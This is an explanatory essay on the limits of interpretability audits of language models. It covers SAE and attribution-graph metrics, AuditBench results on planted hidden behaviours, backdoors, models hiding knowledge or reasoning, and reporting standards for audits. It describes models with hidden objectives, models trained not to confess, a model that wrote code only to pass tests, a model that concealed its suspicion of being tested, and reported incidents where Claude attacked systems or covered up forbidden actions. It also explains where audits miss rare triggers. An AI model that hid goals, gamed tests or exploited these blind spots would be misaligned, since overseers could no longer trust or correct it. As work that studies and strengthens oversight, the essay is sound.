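Another common measure, loss recovered, replaces the model's vectors with reconstructions and checks how well the model still predicts text:

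$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the prediction loss when zeros replace the vectors. If that is 12, the normal loss is 2 and the loss with the SAE is 2.5, the SAE recovers 95 percent. The percentage is this high only because a model that receives zeros predicts so badly. Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since improvements get harder as the loss falls. He estimated that adding one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The percentage is still just as misleading, although SAEs have changed since then.

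Error nodes in an attribution graph represent what the dictionary fails to reproduce. They have links to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so an auditor who traces an answer back to an error node can go no further. The graph's output matches the model's exactly because the method adds the errors back in, so the match doesn't measure how good the explanation is. When Ameisen and colleagues left the errors out, their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the model on 50 percent of prompts. They had chosen prompts where the model was right but less than 80 percent confident.

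Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of every link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to one. If $A_{ts}$ is the scaled link from node $s$ to node $t$, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Let $y$ be the output and $u_t$ the influence of node $t$ on it, with $u_y = 1$. Der and colleagues describe the two scores in words, which amount to

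$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t u_t\,\big(1 - \sum_{e \in \text{errors}} A_{te}\big)}{\sum_t u_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{i \in \text{input tokens}} B_{yi}$$

Completeness is the share of nodes' input that doesn't come from errors. It covers every node with incoming links and gives more weight to influential ones. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens.

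Suppose every node on a path gets 90 percent of its input from the node before it and 10 percent from an error. Completeness is 0.9 for a path of any length, but replacement is 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Features that can write to all later layers | 0.80 | 0.61 |
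| Separate features for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores probably differ mostly because the path lengths do. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the first dictionary and 3.7 with the second. If features supplied 80 percent of the input at each step, the replacement score would be 0.60 over 2.3 steps, and if they supplied 78 percent, it would be 0.40 over 3.7 steps.

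People usually look at a pruned graph, which explains less than the full graph. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58.

A high score can also overstate how well anyone understands the model. Both scores take the attention pattern as given, so a graph could score a perfect 1 without explaining why any head attended to the tokens it did. They also count a feature as explained even if its label is wrong. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They caught the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, which isn't possible for a concept like refusal.

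Der and colleagues studied 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. Both scores rose as conversations got longer, but the graphs' predictions about what would happen if someone changed a feature became less accurate. An auditor who relied on the scores alone would have trusted the graphs of longer conversations more.

Changing features and measuring the effects is a better check. Across 20 prompts, the influence that Ameisen and colleagues' graphs predicted between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same change in the graph's model and the original, then compared whole layers. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

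### How a good average can hide a gap

If an SAE has an error of 10 percent on 995 tokens and misses five others completely, its average error is 10.45 percent, assuming all the vectors are about equally long. Nobody would notice the extra 0.45 percentage points, even if those five tokens contained the instruction the model followed. The disguised malware request is a real example of this, since error nodes covered nearly all the disguised words.

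Errors can also be concentrated in one part of every conversation. Der and colleagues trained SAEs only on a chatbot's replies and tested them on both replies and users' messages. At layer 21, the error was 0.088 on replies and 0.272 on users' messages. Training on both reduced the error on users' messages to 0.101 and left the error on replies unchanged. An auditor who quoted only the error on replies would understate the error on users' messages by a factor of about three.

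Completeness partly avoids this problem within a prompt because it gives more weight to nodes that influence the output. But an average over many prompts would still hide a prompt like the malware request. Auditors could list the tokens and prompts with the largest errors and read them. The list will often include unusual text, some of it harmless, but the tools are least reliable on such text.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

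Researchers can estimate an audit's chance of success by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They made four versions of each behaviour by planting it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

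The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most audits it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
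| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all, which the agent rarely did by itself. None of the three best tools reads the model's activations.

Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models trained on example conversations and given the weaker training, they made almost no difference. For models given the stronger training, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

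SAEs gave little benefit on average, but they helped with some models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent found one version of this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for regulation and criticism of government gave the agent topics to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the tools that had a helper model.

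Auditors can put these rates into the formula for a clean result. If a model has a 10 percent chance of a hidden problem, a clean audit with the best tool lowers that chance to about 4.5 percent. On the hardest models, where the average success rate was 22.2 percent, a clean audit lowers the chance only to 8 percent. These figures overstate the audit's value, because an agent that makes ten guesses will usually get at least nine wrong. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study can't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model.

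Repeating an audit helps less than it seems to, because the agent tends to miss the same behaviours each time. Using only chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

### Whether the gaps explain the failures

Sheshadri and colleagues offer three reasons why a useful tool may not help the agent. The agent may not use it enough, may follow false leads, or may fail to turn good evidence into the right guess. None of these reasons involves a tool missing word order, attention patterns or very large activations, so AuditBench provides no evidence that any of these gaps caused an audit to fail.

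In some failures, the tool had found the relevant information, but the agent did not make good use of it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which an average could easily miss. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

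The gaps could still have mattered, because the study didn't compare tools that differed only in having a particular gap. The SAE tool read layer 50 of the model's 80 on 50 general prompts and took the 50 strongest features at each token position. A language model then judged whether the features at each position had a common theme, and the tool discarded positions where they didn't. This probably removed a lot of noise, but it could also have removed positions where the SAE had split one piece of information into features that looked unrelated.

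The choice of prompts may matter even more. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that used activations helped the agent find it. General prompts are unlikely to include a message from an Anthropic researcher. If none did, the SAE and the activation oracle never received the relevant activations, and even a perfect dictionary would have missed the behaviour.

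A direct test would be to give the agent the same SAE features with and without a running average over recent tokens, or the same attribution graph with and without query-key attribution. Any difference in the agent's success would come from the missing information.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself makes an audit less dependent on prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each MLP neuron before and after further training. They use the changes to find hidden behaviours from the weights, including backdoors, which only appear when the input contains a trigger. But an auditor needs the earlier version, and could miss a behaviour that depends mainly on changes to attention.

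AuditBench may also make audits look easier than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the kind of narrow training it uses changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged during ordinary training could be more spread out across the activations.

### Tools that describe activations in words

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done better in audits. In an automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

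Each description covers the vector at one position, so the auditor has to choose which positions to read. If a transcript has 10,000 tokens and each description is 100 words long, reading them all at a single layer would mean reading a million words. If the auditor instead reads 50 positions at random, and 20 positions in the transcript contain signs of a problem, the chance of reading at least one of those 20 is about 10 percent.

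In AuditBench, the activation oracle answered five questions at every token of the 50 prompts, and its output needed several rounds of filtering before the agent could use it. Describing an average instead could make the output much shorter. Der and colleagues suggest combining their averaging method with natural language autoencoders. This would work for the topic or tone of a reply, but probably not for a hidden instruction.

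Averaging can also affect a tool that reads one position at a time. The Jacobian lens turns a vector from a middle layer into words, using a linear map for each layer. Researchers compute the map by averaging how the model responds to small changes at many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and learns a weight for each group, mostly discarding the groups that give poor results. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original does. However, its map no longer reflects the discarded groups, so auditors should check how well it works on vectors like those.

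### From full explanation to narrower questions

Fully explaining its models is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

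In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind, where their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025.

Tools can be less complete when the question is narrower. Lindsey mentions investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. The investigator already knows which transcript to examine and roughly where the model made its decision. With only a few hundred tokens to study, the investigator can read every position, test several layers and look at individual attention heads. An audit before release has to cover situations that nobody has seen yet, so explaining past incidents well doesn't show that an audit that finds no problems is reliable.

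### How far behavioural tests cover the gaps

Auditors could accept incomplete tools if they also tested the model's behaviour and read its transcripts. A behavioural test runs the whole model, so it includes every attention pattern, token position and large activation. The test measures what the model does, so the result doesn't depend on whether a dictionary splits a concept into pieces. The AuditBench results support this approach, since the best tools there only varied the prompts.

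Behavioural tests cover only the situations someone tries. If 10,000 random tests show no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.03 percent. That rate would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion similar conversations, and the estimate doesn't apply to conversations unlike the tests.

A model can also give reassuring answers for the wrong reason. Shone and Dunlap studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models do badly on tests of that knowledge, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden it rather than removed it.

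Transcripts are becoming less informative too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Behavioural tests and interpretability tools work best together when the model has processed the important text but its output looks normal, as when Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They work less well together when a behaviour depends on a rare trigger, because if no prompt contains the trigger, the behaviour doesn't appear and an SAE or probe has no activation to detect. Since both methods often miss the same cases, their combined miss rate is higher than the product of their separate miss rates.

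### What an audit report should state

A clean result means little unless readers know what the auditors examined. The report should include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Layers | which layers each tool read, and why the auditors chose them |
| Positions | which prompts and transcripts the auditors used, and whether they read every token or a sample |
| Excluded tokens | every token that a tool skipped or a filter removed, with the rule and the number removed |
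| Pooling rule | how the auditors combined readings, the threshold they used and the text lengths they tested |
| Attention | whether the auditors froze attention patterns, and which heads they explained |
| Unexplained remainder | average errors or graph scores, together with the worst tokens and prompts |

The AuditBench SAE tool searches features from one layer, using 50 general prompts and only the positions that pass a filter. Reporting this as "we searched the model's features" would be true, but readers would assume a much broader search. For attribution graphs, the report should give the scores after pruning, because those describe the graph that the auditors read.

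The auditors should also say what text they used to train each tool, since an SAE trained only on replies can do badly on users' messages. The most useful figure would be how often the same tools, with the same settings, find planted behaviours similar to the ones the audit was looking for, because without it readers can't tell how much a clean result should change their minds.
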